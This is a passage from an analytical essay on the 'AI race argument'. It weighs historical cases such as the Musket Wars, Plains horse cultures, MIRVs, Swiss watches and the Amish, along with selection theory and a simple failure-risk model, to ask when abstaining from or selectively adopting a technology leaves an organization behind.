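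The METR experiments are harder to interpret. One programmer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. That could mean the tools had become very good, or that the programmer had lost practice. If programmers lose practice, these experiments overstate the benefit of AI, and the colonoscopy trials may do the same.

GM's problem was that it made poor use of skills its workers still had or could quickly learn. Nobody appears to have tested those skills before and after automation, but former employees of GM's Fremont plant built cars efficiently at NUMMI with far fewer robots than GM's Hamtramck plant had.

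Finally, the firm has to survive until the recovery comes. A company that loses $10 million a year and has $30 million in savings and credit will run out of money in three years, too soon to benefit from a technology that takes five years to pay off. In the study of manufacturers, the plants with the 44% productivity loss also lost about $11 million in profit, roughly what an average plant earned. Unlike a company with many plants, a company with only one probably could not cover one plant's losses for years.

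GM had time to wait, since it stayed in business for 24 years after Hamtramck opened. Its bankruptcy came too late, and had too many other causes, to blame on the robots. Automation did eventually benefit the car industry. According to the Miami Herald, a labour expert told Crain's Detroit that assembling a vehicle now takes 50% to 70% fewer hours of labour than in the 1980s, though robots are not the only reason. The Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift* reports that GM has recently installed new robots at the Hamtramck site. But GM could have bought these better machines without buying the earlier ones. Its spending in the 1980s helped it later only to the extent that GM learned something from it that it could not have learned by waiting, and GM probably learned more from NUMMI for less money.

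## What happened to those who abstained or adopted selectively

General Motors fell behind its rivals over decades, but in a war, a group that lacks its enemy's weapons can lose everything in a few weeks. Military history therefore contains some of the best evidence for the AI race argument.

### New Zealand's Musket Wars

Between 1818 and the early 1830s, Māori tribes fought a series of wars with muskets bought from European traders. According to NZHistory, a New Zealand government website, thousands died in a population of perhaps 100,000, and many more became slaves or refugees. *The musket-wars period*, in the country's online encyclopedia Te Ara, puts the deaths from direct and indirect causes at about 20,000. Te Ara's *Early population estimates* gives perhaps 700 deaths a year from 1810 to 1840, a similar total, but attributes more of the population's decline to introduced diseases.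 All these figures are rough. The NZ Herald reports comparable estimates ranging from 300 to 2,000 deaths a year.

Muskets were little help at first. Ngāpuhi, a tribe from the far north, first used them in battle at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808. Ngāti Whātua warriors with traditional hand weapons ambushed Ngāpuhi and won, exploiting the guns' slow reloading. NZHistory's *Hongi Hika* recounts that the Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika lost two brothers there, but by 1815 was convinced that muskets would work in sufficient numbers.

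European ships called most often at the Bay of Islands, in Ngāpuhi territory, which gave the tribe a near monopoly on guns (Hepburn-Roper, 2022, *Firearms on the fringe of empire*). The Ngāpuhi chief Hongi Hika visited England in 1820, and on the way home he traded most of the gifts he had received there for 300 muskets in Sydney. From 1821 he led large armies against tribes from what is now Auckland to Rotorua. They crushed their opponents, killing many people and taking about 2,000 captives in 1821 alone. Threatened tribes "had no choice but to buy their own guns", according to NZHistory.

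Most of Hongi's victims had little chance to buy muskets before he attacked, so they were not abstainers in the strict sense. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands come closer because their law forbade killing, though renouncing warfare goes much further than declining one weapon. In 1835 two armed Māori tribes arrived by European ship, killed about 300 Moriori and enslaved most of the rest. These cases show that being unarmed could be fatal, whatever the reason for it.

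Tribes that did arm suffered hardship to buy muskets. In 1820 a musket cost 200 baskets of potatoes or up to 15 pigs, according to Te Ara's *Musket costs*, so 300 muskets would have cost 60,000 baskets. Traders also accepted a ton of flax fibre for one or two muskets, and inland tribes exchanged three to five slaves for a gun. People moved to swamps where flax grew and neglected their food crops, which damaged their health, according to An Encyclopaedia of New Zealand's *Maori Uses* (1966). Some Māori starved while others sold pork and potatoes to visiting ships. Buyers also came to depend on Europeans for gunpowder, lead and repairs, according to Te Papa's *War, migration, and change*.

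Hongi's advantage lasted only a few years. His force against the Rotorua tribes in 1823 numbered 3,000, but his next, in 1825, had only 350 men, since warriors also had to farm and fish. Other tribes bought guns and rebuilt their forts with trenches and firing positions. NZHistory's *End of the wars* reports that by the 1830s most tribes were heavily armed and quick victories no longer seemed possible. Hepburn-Roper found that traders exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand during that decade. Hongi's 300 muskets had changed the balance of power because his enemies had so few, but once most tribes were armed, additional muskets mostly offset one another.

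Historians disagree about how far muskets caused the wars. Earlier historians blamed contact with Europeans and their weapons. Angela Ballara argues that the wars followed Māori custom, often settled old scores, and would have happened anyway, though muskets made them more destructive. Ballara and James Belich give more weight to the potato. Custom required men to grow kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, but women and slaves could grow potatoes, so men were free to fight, and potatoes fed them on long campaigns. According to NZHistory's *The Musket Wars*, Tom Brooking doubts that muskets were much use beyond 50 metres except in large numbers.

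If Ballara is right, New Zealand would still have had wars without muskets, but they would have been less deadly and less expensive. Each tribe was safer with muskets as long as its neighbours might be armed, yet most tribes ended up poorer and no more secure than before anyone had them. Some tribes did gain permanently. Ngāti Toa fought its way south in 1822 and kept much of the land it took, and a colonial court later fixed tribal boundaries as they had stood in 1840. The eventual stalemate came too late to help the tribes that lost this land. British unease about the traders' role in the wars also contributed to the decision to colonize New Zealand in 1840, and colonization eventually took much of the independence of winners and losers alike.

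### Horses on the North American Plains

Horses had a similar effect among the Native nations of the Great Plains, but over a much longer period. Hämäläinen argues in *The Rise and Fall of Plains Indian Horse Cultures* (2003) that historians had put too much emphasis on success. Horses helped people hunt, trade, travel and fight, but they also damaged grassland and bison herds, widened inequality and intensified warfare.

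The Apaches learned to ride by the 1650s but kept farming. The Comanches, who arrived later, relied entirely on horses, hunting and raiding. Their herds needed the grass and water of the river valleys, which were also the only good places for Apache gardens. Farming tied the Apaches to places that mounted raiders could easily find. *The Kinetic Empires of Native American Nomads* describes how the Comanches and their Ute allies pushed them out of one river valley after another. By the early 1760s almost no Apache bands remained on the southern Plains.

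The Apaches had adopted horses and still lost to a rival that used them more fully, which is strong evidence for the race argument. On the upper Missouri, the Mandans, Hidatsas and Arikaras chose to keep only one or two horses per household and trade the rest. Their farms prospered for a time, but Lakota riders besieged their villages and forced them to pay tribute in corn. Smallpox spread easily in the crowded villages. An epidemic in 1837–38 left very few Mandans alive and killed about half of the Arikaras and a third of the Hidatsas.

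Full adoption brought different troubles, and Hämäläinen's comparison suggests that the size of the herds mattered:

| People | Horses per household | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Comanches and Kiowas | About 35, including mules | Dominated trade on the southern Plains, then ran short of bison |
| Lakotas | About 20 | Became the strongest power on the northern Plains and resisted the US Army into the 1870s |
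| Crows | 15 to 22 | Became wealthy traders, then lost ground to raiders and disease |
| Most far northern peoples | 1 to 5 | Fought one another over scarce horses for half a century |
| Mandans, Hidatsas and Arikaras | 1 or 2 | Kept farming but suffered sieges and epidemics |

A Comanche family owned five or six times as many animals as it needed for hunting and moving camp. The surplus was for trade, but it competed with bison for winter grazing along the rivers. By the 1830s bison were seriously depleted on the Texas Plains. Without enough food, the Comanches could not recover from epidemics, and their numbers fell from about 20,000 in the 1820s to fewer than 5,000 in the 1860s.

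Horses also divided communities. Rich Blackfoot men lent horses to poorer hunters and took between half and all of the bison robes they brought back. A man with many horses could pay for more wives, who prepared more robes for him to sell. The additional wives often had few possessions and suffered violence from their husbands.

The Lakotas kept moderate herds partly because harsh winters made larger ones hard to maintain, and bison stayed fairly plentiful in their territory until the mid-1840s. The Lakotas were also numerous, had strong allies and largely escaped the epidemics that weakened their neighbours, so herd size alone cannot explain their success. Drought, American settlers' trails and commercial hunters also reduced the bison, and the United States would probably have conquered the Plains even if nobody there had owned a horse. Horses clearly increased inequality and ecological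 strain, but it is uncertain whether they left the Plains nations weaker overall against the United States. But a nation that refused horses would have been nearly helpless against neighbours who had them.

### Multiple warheads on nuclear missiles

Neither Ngāpuhi nor the Comanches could easily have foreseen how their technology would later cause them trouble. The United States had more warning about MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and aim each at a different target. American officials justified them partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. But when a treaty strictly limited such defences in 1972, the arms race "didn't skip a beat", according to Arms Control Wonk (2016).

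Putting several warheads on each missile makes it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 missiles in underground silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys only 500 missiles and has none left. If each carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 by firing 667, and keeps 333 in reserve. Each country therefore has more reason to fear a first strike, even though the two are still equally armed.

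The United States began deploying MIRVs in 1970 and had about 2,200 warheads on its land-based missiles by the middle of the decade. The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year, according to *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). It had larger missiles and relied more on land-based ones, so it overtook the United States in land-based warheads. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, an official history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, describes the fear that a couple of hundred accurate Soviet missiles could destroy the American Minuteman force in a surprise attack.

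*Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a Wilson Center paper, calls the American decision self-defeating. President Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped to restore nuclear superiority but misjudged how fast the Soviet Union would catch up. On 3 December 1974, according to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. The 2016 article says such regrets lack candour. Kissinger later wrote in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* that full Soviet deployment would have put American land-based missiles at risk by the early 1980s.

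The danger may have been smaller than American officials believed, as the title of *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* suggests. The United States also had missiles on submarines, which a surprise attack could not easily destroy. American restraint alone might not have prevented the problem, since the Soviet Union might have developed MIRVs anyway. A mutual ban might have prevented it. Both governments proposed one in 1970, but the United States insisted on inspections that the Soviet Union would not accept, and the Soviet Union wanted to allow continued testing.

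By 2014 the United States had partly reversed its decision to use multiple warheads, reducing every land-based missile to a single warhead while keeping several on each submarine-launched missile. It could do this without waiting for Russia because the submarines gave it another way to retaliate. Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* advises China, India and Pakistan to limit their use of multiple warheads and proceed slowly.

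### Swiss mechanical watches

A company that doesn't adopt a new technology can sometimes choose different customers. In December 1969 the Japanese company Seiko began selling the first quartz wristwatch, which keeps time by the vibrations of a crystal. Quartz watches soon became cheaper and far more accurate than mechanical ones. Swiss engineers had built their own quartz prototype in 1967, but much of the Swiss industry kept making mechanical watches.

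Between 1970 and the mid-1980s, the number of Swiss watch companies fell from about 1,600 to about 600, and employment from about 90,000 to little more than 30,000. Quartz was only one cause. The Swiss franc also more than doubled against the dollar during the 1970s, which made all Swiss exports more expensive, and many of the firms were very small.

Mechanical watches nevertheless recovered. Ryan Raffaelli of Harvard Business School, who studied the industry's history from 1970 to 2008, argues that Swiss watchmakers gave the mechanical watch a new meaning by selling it as a piece of craftsmanship and a sign of status rather than mainly as an instrument for telling the time. In the early 1980s two entrepreneurs revived Blancpain, a dormant brand, and advertised that it had never made a quartz watch and never would. By 2008 mechanical watches were a minority of the watches Switzerland exported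 but brought in most of the export revenue.

Looking only at the brands that survived exaggerates this success. A luxury market can support a few hundred companies with famous names, but not the many firms that used to make cheap, simple mechanical watches. Their customers mostly wanted to know the time, and quartz watches were more accurate and cost less, so the race argument was largely right for these firms.

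In 1983 Swiss manufacturers launched the Swatch, an inexpensive plastic quartz watch, and its profits helped the group that owned Omega and other mechanical brands recover. The group adopted quartz selectively, using it where price mattered and keeping mechanical movements where buyers valued the workmanship. Toyota similarly used robots for welding but not for most final assembly.

Early adoption did not guarantee survival. Intel, the American chip maker, bought a digital watch company in 1972 and left the business in 1978. Texas Instruments, which helped drive prices down to about $10, stopped making watches in 1981. A fair comparison would need failure rates for both adopters and abstainers, including the American electronics firms that appear in few histories of watchmaking. Even without those rates, the history shows that abstainers do not always lose, though it gives little reason to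 think that abstaining works in a mass market.

### The Old Order Amish

The Amish, a Christian group with farming roots, have kept many modern technologies out of their homes for more than a century. Their North American population grew from about 5,000 in 1900 to 178,000 in 2000 and 400,000 in 2024. It doubles roughly every 20 years, although few outsiders join. Measured by membership, the Amish are among the most successful communities on the continent.

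The Old Order Amish adopt technology selectively. Each church district, usually of 25 to 40 families, follows a set of rules called the Ordnung, which its members reaffirm before communion twice a year. A typical district forbids members to own cars but lets them hire a driver. It may keep telephones out of houses but allow one in a shed that several families share. In Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, Amish farmers use tractor engines to power machinery at the barn but pull their equipment through the fields with horses.

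These distinctions follow fairly consistently from asking what a device will do to the community, though they can look arbitrary. A car lets people live, work and make friends far from their neighbours, whereas a horse and buggy keeps most daily life within a few miles. A telephone in the kitchen interrupts family life more than one at the end of the lane. Some districts let a few members try a device before the church decides, and can forbid it later if they dislike the results.

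Deciding together also protects members from competing with each other. Among the Sámi herders, each new snowmobile increased the pressure on the others to buy one. An Amish farmer who declines a tractor knows that his Amish neighbours have to do without one too. He still competes with other American farmers, but he does not lose his place in the community for being slower.

Amish rules on technology change under economic pressure. When milk buyers in the 1960s demanded refrigerated tanks, church leaders in Lancaster approved tanks cooled by diesel engines so that farmers could keep their market. They still did not allow milk collection on Sundays.

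Large families explain most of the growth of the Amish. If a couple has six children and 85% stay in the church, roughly the usual share, about five members replace two. If couples had two children and the same share stayed, the community would shrink by 15% each generation. Restrictions on technology may help keep young people in the church, and in the large settlement around Holmes County, Ohio, stricter groups do keep more of their children. But stricter groups also differ in how they treat members who leave, so technology may not be the reason. Amish communities in Europe did not survive, and a study of only the American Amish would miss them. The last one merged with a Mennonite congregation in 1937.

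The Amish also depend on organizations that do not share their rules. They refuse military service, but the United States still defends them. The Moriori were also pacifists, and no state protected them when armed men arrived. In 1965 Congress exempted self-employed Amish people from Social Security, the public pension system, and in 1972 the Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to end their children's schooling after the eighth grade. In the largest Amish settlements, most men no longer farm, and many build furniture or houses for customers who own cars and computers. Hospitals treat Amish patients with modern equipment.

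### Technologies that states and firms left alone

Abstention may be more common than it seems, because people rarely write histories of things that nobody built. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of technology law, makes this argument in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) and lists dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, weather weapons, an early Soviet computer network, and most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered.

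A list of abandoned technologies counts against the race argument only if the technologies would have made their owners stronger. Some entries fail this test at once. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for thousands of years because nobody had thought of it, so they were not abstainers. Other projects had little to offer, or had good substitutes:

| Technology | Likely advantage | What the abstainer had instead |
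|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-powered aircraft | Small, given their weight, cost and radiation | Refuelling in the air and long-range missiles |
| A bomb of 10 gigatons | Little or none for any realistic target | Many smaller nuclear weapons |
| French hovertrains | Uncertain, since they needed special tracks | High-speed trains that could use ordinary rails |
| Biological weapons, in the United States after 1969 | Doubtful, since they were slow and hard to control | Nuclear weapons |
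| New American nuclear power stations after 1978 | Moderate, but at a high and rising cost | Coal and gas |
| Nuclear weapons, in South Korea and Taiwan | Probably large | American protection |
| Firearms, in Japan under the Tokugawa rulers | Large in war | Internal peace and distance from enemies |

American companies did not start building any new nuclear power stations between 1978 and 2013, yet the country's economy more than doubled. France built many in those years and did not overtake the United States. More nuclear power might have made the United States richer and its air cleaner, but the loss was much too small to let another country overtake it. Opponents of nuclear power could therefore succeed without asking their country to fall behind its rivals.

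Biological weapons are a harder test of abstention because a rival cheated. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning such weapons. The Soviet Union secretly continued to develop them on a large scale. The United States suffered no evident military disadvantage, since it could answer any attack with nuclear weapons. An abstainer can therefore survive a rival's cheating, but the United States did so only because it had another weapon at least as powerful.

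The last two rows are the best counterexamples, since nuclear weapons and firearms were clearly useful. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure, and both relied on the United States to deter their enemies. The Tokugawa case is weaker than Maas's phrase "firearms ban" suggests, because the rulers only restricted making and owning guns. They and the regional lords kept stocks of guns, and many farmers used them against animals. After 1615 Japan had little internal war for two centuries and no neighbour that tried to invade, so its guns could fall behind Europe's without much risk.

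Maas concedes that reasons for restraint are often hard to establish. Officials may have abandoned a project because of its dangers or because they thought it would not work. Outsiders can also wrongly assume that anything abandoned was useless. Maas suggests that restraint was easier where development was long and uncertain with no profit along the way, where one institution controlled the technology, or where the public disliked it. He considers these features absent or weaker for AI.

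Over longer periods, competition has not always favoured the societies with more technology. *No True Scotland*, a later essay in Maas's series on technological history, grants that early farming states tended to outcompete their herding neighbours, but adds that some states fell to rivals with fewer technologies and that complicated supply chains left others more exposed to ecological shocks. Its main example is the Sea Peoples, raiders who attacked states around the eastern Mediterranean about 1200 BC. Historians still argue over how much they caused the region's collapse and how much they were fleeing it, so the example is suggestive at best.

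### What protected the abstainers

A separate market worked for mechanical watches because buyers wanted something quartz could not supply. Such a market has limited room and depends on customers' tastes, which an abstainer can influence but not control. Blancpain could use its refusal to make quartz watches as a selling point partly because most other companies had adopted quartz. A thousand brands making the same promise would have had to share the same few wealthy buyers.

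Outside protection can make up for even very large disadvantages, as it does for the Amish. But the protector may leave or change its mind, so the abstainer depends on an ally instead of a technology. By 1996, Ukraine had returned the Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory in exchange for security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Those assurances did not stop Russia from invading in 2014 and again in 2022, though it is unclear whether Ukraine could have made the warheads usable, because Moscow had controlled their codes.

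When rivals all abstain from a technology, none of them gains an advantage from it over the others. Such restraint is easiest to maintain when cheating gains little, as with biological weapons, or when each side can see what the other is doing. Neither condition held in the MIRV talks of 1970, because a few extra warheads inside a missile were valuable and hard to detect from outside. The Māori tribes had no authority above them that could enforce a ban on muskets, and traders who profited from each sale would have had a strong incentive to break one.

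Abstaining is less risky when an organization can still adopt later, and waiting can save money. Muskets became cheaper over time, so tribes that survived long enough to buy late paid less. Japan began buying modern weapons in earnest after American warships arrived in 1853, which was still early enough to preserve its independence. But regional lords who had armed and reorganized faster than the Tokugawa government helped overthrow it in 1868.

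How long an abstainer can wait depends on how soon a rival can harm it and how quickly it can buy and learn the technology. Swiss manufacturers were able to launch the Swatch 14 years after Seiko's first quartz watch because customers left gradually and banks were willing to finance a rescue. The tribes near Auckland had only a few months between Hongi's return from Sydney in 1821 and the arrival of his army, and he controlled the nearest port where muskets were sold.

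## When competition punishes weakened adopters, and when it does not

Swiss watchmakers had far more time to respond to competition than the tribes near Auckland did. According to premise 3 of the race argument, relative strength determines which organizations survive, and does so before the harm from adoption sets in. Whether this is true depends on how quickly and reliably competition eliminates weaker organizations.

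### Survival by relative strength

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists can predict which kinds of firm will last without assuming that managers know what they are doing. Profitable firms survive while those making losses disappear, whatever their managers' reasoning. Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only people still driving are those on that road, who got there by luck rather than foresight.

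In Alchian's account, a firm only has to be better at its work than its actual rivals to survive: "the award goes to the relatively fastest, even if all the competitors loaf". A loss of skill that affects every competitor equally therefore drives none of them out of business. Competition hurts a weakened adopter only if some rival has avoided the same loss, usually by not adopting the technology or by adopting it selectively.

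Kenneth Waltz made a similar argument about states in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He argued that states that put ideology before expedience or depend too much on others tend to decline, and the rest copy whatever seems to work. *Reckless States and Realism* (2009) quotes him as writing that those who follow successful practices "more often rise to the top" while others "fall by the wayside". Because he wrote "more often", his claim is about tendencies and is closer to the weak reading of the race argument than to the strong one. *Realism, reckless states, and natural selection* (Rendall 2022) traces his argument to Alchian and other economists of the time, although Waltz did not cite them.

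### Where selection is slow or absent

The economist Edith Penrose objected in 1952 that new firms, unlike animals, don't inevitably appear faster than their environment can support them. Competition is therefore often too mild to leave only the best-adapted firms.

Rendall points out that her objection applies even more strongly to states. Few states disappear, and those that do have mostly disappeared in waves, around the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. Sweden, Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands all stopped competing as great powers and outlived stronger states that kept competing. Location can matter more than policy. Germany invaded Belgium and Norway in 1940 but not Switzerland or Sweden, and it is hard to believe that wiser Swiss and Swedish policy explains the difference.

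Waltz answered that great powers still rise and fall even if they survive as states. Rendall accepts this and concludes that states survive easily but have a hard time remaining great powers. A state that abstains from an important technology may therefore lose influence but keep its territory, people and government. That is a serious loss for a government that wants to lead, but much less serious than the displacement the race argument predicts.

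Weak selection also protects adopters that have harmed themselves. A tax office whose staff forget how to check its software has no rival that could take over its taxpayers. When General Motors went bankrupt in 2009, the US government put about $50 billion into keeping it in business. Competition does not correct a harmful adoption in such cases, so someone inside the organization, its owner or a government has to notice the damage and act.

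Strong competition can also remove the more efficient firm. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) reviews mathematical models in which firms grow by reinvesting their profits. In some of these, inefficient firms drive out efficient ones because prices change as firms grow. For example, a production method may be the cheapest while few firms use it, but lose that advantage once its users bid up the price of the materials it needs.

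### Adoption by imitation

A technology can spread through an industry without any non-adopter going out of business, because firms copy one another. Alchian expected this wherever managers cannot tell in advance what will work, so they look for features that successful firms share and adopt them. Copying also protects managers from blame, since a failed departure from common practice becomes "inexcusable". Trial and error is a poor substitute for copying when conditions keep changing, because a firm cannot tell whether the new tool or something else changed its results.

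*The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment, run inside a Bank of Italy survey, on how firms respond to their rivals' adoption. About 3,000 Italian firms estimated what share of similar-sized firms in their sector used AI or robots. Most guessed too low, by an average of about 25 percentage points. The researchers told a random half of the firms the actual share, based on the previous year's survey. All the firms then said how many competitors they expected to use these technologies by 2027, and whether they planned to do so themselves.

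The information raised the share of competitors that firms expected would adopt the technologies from 19% to 27%. It also raised the share of firms that planned to use robots from 37.6% to 44.3%. The share planning to use predictive AI rose by 2.1 points and the share planning to use generative AI fell by 0.2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out increases of about 7 and 5 points, respectively. Cullen and colleagues suggest that AI had less room to grow, since about half of the uninformed firms already planned to use it, and that firms may be slower to follow rivals that are only experimenting. The figure given to firms also combined AI and robots, so firms could not tell from it how common either one was.

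A later experiment did find an effect on AI. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, in *Innovation without borders*, surveyed 3,316 firms in 12 European Union countries in late 2025. Half of them learned how many similar firms had invested in AI, both in their own country and in Germany, France and Italy. These firms planned to put 10.1% of their investment over the next year into AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. The increase came from their beliefs about firms at home, and beliefs about foreign firms had no significant effect. The Italian analysis may have missed such a change because it counted only whether a firm planned to use AI, not how much. Both experiments measured plans, which firms do not always carry out.

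Imitation can multiply a small initial increase in adoption. In the Italian study, each extra percentage point of expected adoption among competitors raised a firm's chance of planning to use robots by 0.704 points. If firms kept responding to each other at that rate, a subsidy that directly persuaded 1% of firms would eventually lead about 3.4% to adopt, the sum of 1 + 0.704 + 0.704² and so on. This illustration is rough because the firms' expectations covered AI as well as robots, but it shows how widespread belief in the race argument could produce much of the adoption that the argument predicts.

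Firms may follow their rivals out of fear of falling behind, or because they take a rival's decision as a sign that the technology is useful. The experiments cannot cleanly separate these motives. In Italy the effect was no weaker in markets dominated by a few firms, where fear should matter less, so learning from rivals probably played a part. In the 12-country study the effect was stronger where the domestic market was less concentrated, which fits fear of falling behind better. A firm that tries to learn from its rivals can still be misled, because they may have been copying too.

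A practice can even spread after harming the organization that started it. Rendall's example is modern nationalism, which helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe. Germans copied it, and a united, nationalistic Germany later overshadowed France.

### When rare failures outweigh faster growth

A simple model shows how often an adopter can fail before an abstainer does better. Suppose an adopter's strength grows by a share g each year and an abstainer's by a smaller share h. Each year the adopter also has a probability p of a failure, such as a cyberattack or the sudden loss of a supplier, that destroys a share L of its strength. The model leaves out gradual skill erosion, which would lower g over time.

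An adopter that starts with a strength of 1 and has k failures in n years ends up with a strength of (1 + g)ⁿ(1 − L)ᵏ. An abstainer with the same start has (1 + h)ⁿ. Over a very long period, failures occur in a share of years close to p, so k is close to pn. Taking logarithms and dividing by n gives the condition under which the abstainer wins in the typical long run:

ln(1 + g) + p·ln(1 − L) < ln(1 + h)

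Let g be 5%, h 3% and L 50%. On the logarithmic scale, the adopter gains about 0.0192 on the abstainer in each year without a failure and loses 0.693 with each failure. One failure therefore cancels 36 years of faster growth, so the threshold for p is about 2.8%, or one failure every 36 years on average.

At p = 3%, then, the abstainer typically wins in the long run. But the adopter still has about a 74% chance (0.97¹⁰) of being ahead after ten years, because it leads as long as it has had no failures, and a single failure in that time is enough to put it behind. The outcomes differ because failures are rare and large. Most adopters get through a decade without one and look stronger than the abstainer, while about a quarter lose more than they could regain in a generation.

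The table gives the adopter's chance of being ahead at other levels of risk:

| Yearly risk of failure (p) | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 91% | 92% |
| 3% | 74% | 47% | 56% | 42% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 28% | 12% |
| 10% | 35% | 7% | 3% | 0.2% |

Some of the chances rise between 25 and 50 years because, from year 37 on, an adopter can have had one failure and still lead. At a risk of 3%, just above the threshold, the adopter would still be ahead about a third of the time after 1,000 years. At 10%, its chance of being ahead falls below half within seven years. Because the condition describes the long run, it is a useful guide to real competition only when the risk is well above the threshold.

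The left side of the condition is the logarithm of the adopter's geometric mean growth, the steady yearly rate that would lead to the same typical result. The same arithmetic applies to investors. In the markets Blume and Easley model, wealth goes to the traders whose share of it has the highest expected growth rate, a principle related to John Kelly's 1956 rule for repeated betting. Traders who take extra risks can earn higher average returns and still lose their share of the wealth. Blume and Easley also describe a model by Dutta and Radner in which firms that maximize the expected payout to their owners keep so little money in reserve that a run of losses can bankrupt any of them.

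This problem doesn't show up in averages. At p = 3%, the average strength of a large group of adopters grows by 3.4% a year, faster than the abstainer's 3%. After 100 years, the abstainer has 19 times its original strength. Adopters average 29 times theirs, but the median adopter, which has had three failures, has only 16. The average is high because about a fifth of adopters have had one failure or none and have grown to 66 or 132 times their original strength.

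This matters to an abstainer with many rivals, because it has to survive the luckiest of them as well as the typical one. If it faces ten adopters whose failures are independent, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one has had no failure after 25 years. That adopter is about 62% stronger than the abstainer. An abstainer can therefore choose the policy that is better for a typical organization and still lose its market to a rival that took a bad risk and was lucky.

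### Conquest, shared failures and repair

An adopter may conquer the abstainer before the long-run outcome is reached. If it can do so once it is 20% stronger, it needs ten years without a failure. The chance of that is 74% when the yearly risk of failure is 3%, and still 35% when the risk is 10%.

But if an abstainer can also conquer a rival once it is 20% stronger, any failure in the first ten years gives it the chance, because a failure halves the adopter's strength. The adopter then wins more often than not as long as p is below about 6.7%. Quick, decisive contests can therefore favour adoption even when the risk is more than twice the level that makes it a losing policy in the long run.

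Failures that hit all adopters at once help an abstainer much more than separate failures do. If the ten adopters share every failure, as the users of one faulty security update might, none can be luckier than the rest. The abstainer's chance of being ahead of all ten after 25 years rises from 0.2% with separate failures to 53% with shared ones.

Some losses also fall on firms that don't adopt the technology. In Falk and Tsoukalas's model, as Yang and colleagues describe it, automation saves each firm labour costs, but the lost jobs reduce consumer spending. A firm that keeps its workers sells to the same poorer customers, so it loses sales because of its rivals' decisions without saving on labour. Competition makes this kind of harm worse because a firm can't escape it by holding back alone.

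Repair changes the result most. If an adopter fully recovers within five years of each failure and then continues on its old path, its losses don't compound, and it wins in the long run whatever the value of p. It is still vulnerable while it recovers, which is about 14% of the time at a risk of 3%. Partial recovery also helps a lot. An adopter that regains four fifths of what it lost has a lasting loss of only 10%, which raises the threshold for p from 2.8% to 18%.

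The loss from a failure may also grow over time as people forget how to work without the technology. When a failure would take away 20% of an adopter's strength, the threshold is 8.6%, so an adopter with a yearly risk of 5% is below it. By the time a failure would take away 50%, the same adopter is above the threshold, although the technology is as reliable as before. Keeping a few people in practice at working without it could prevent this, and would be worth some loss of growth.

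### What the historical record leaves out

The values of p and L are unknown for real organizations, and history is a biased source for estimating them. Adopters that failed badly often disappear, along with the information about them. Jerker Denrell, a researcher on organizations, calls this the undersampling of failure. Krakovsky (2004), in an article for Stanford's business school, describes a seminar at which Denrell heard that people who had founded several companies were unusually persistent and good at winning support for ideas that others doubted. Denrell realized that spectacular failure requires the same qualities. Risky strategies tend to end very well or very badly, so studying only the survivors makes risk look like a cause of success.

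Leaving out the firms that closed can reverse a study's conclusion. Suppose 1,000 firms adopt a technology and 1,000 abstain, with the same growth rates as before, but each adopter has a 3% chance of closing permanently every year. After 25 years, 467 adopters are left, each 62% larger than an abstainer. A researcher who compares only surviving firms will conclude that adoption greatly benefits firms. But the adopters' combined size is about 24% smaller than the abstainers', because 533 adopters have closed.

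Abstainers that lost can be just as hard to find. A conquered people leaves few documents, and the conquerors write most of the histories. Blancpain advertises its past, but nobody does that for a watchmaker that closed in 1975. A researcher who studies only surviving abstainers will find those with loyal customers, remote territory or a strong protector, and may conclude that abstaining is safe.

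The record leaves out organizations that disappeared, which makes both adopting and abstaining look safer than they were. We can't assume these two errors cancel out, because their sizes depend on how many adopters and how many abstainers disappeared, and the record doesn't show that. Researchers also choose topics with plenty of data. Denrell and Kovacs (2008) point out in *Selective Sampling of Empirical Settings in Organizational Studies* that this leads researchers to study widely used practices. They are therefore likely to miss technologies that a few organizations tried and dropped.

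Even long survival proves little by itself. Alchian borrows an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if heirs took over the game, about a dozen would remain after 1,000 years. A company that has lasted a century may owe its survival to similar luck, and nobody can judge how likely that is without knowing how many companies started.

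Famous failures have the opposite problem. The Afghan air force and General Motors' robots are well documented because they went wrong on a scale that attracted inspectors, journalists and historians. An organization that adopted a technology and did a little better attracts none of them. A dozen striking cases of harmful adoption can show that a kind of harm is possible and how it happens, but not how often, because they might come from 20 adoptions or from 20,000.

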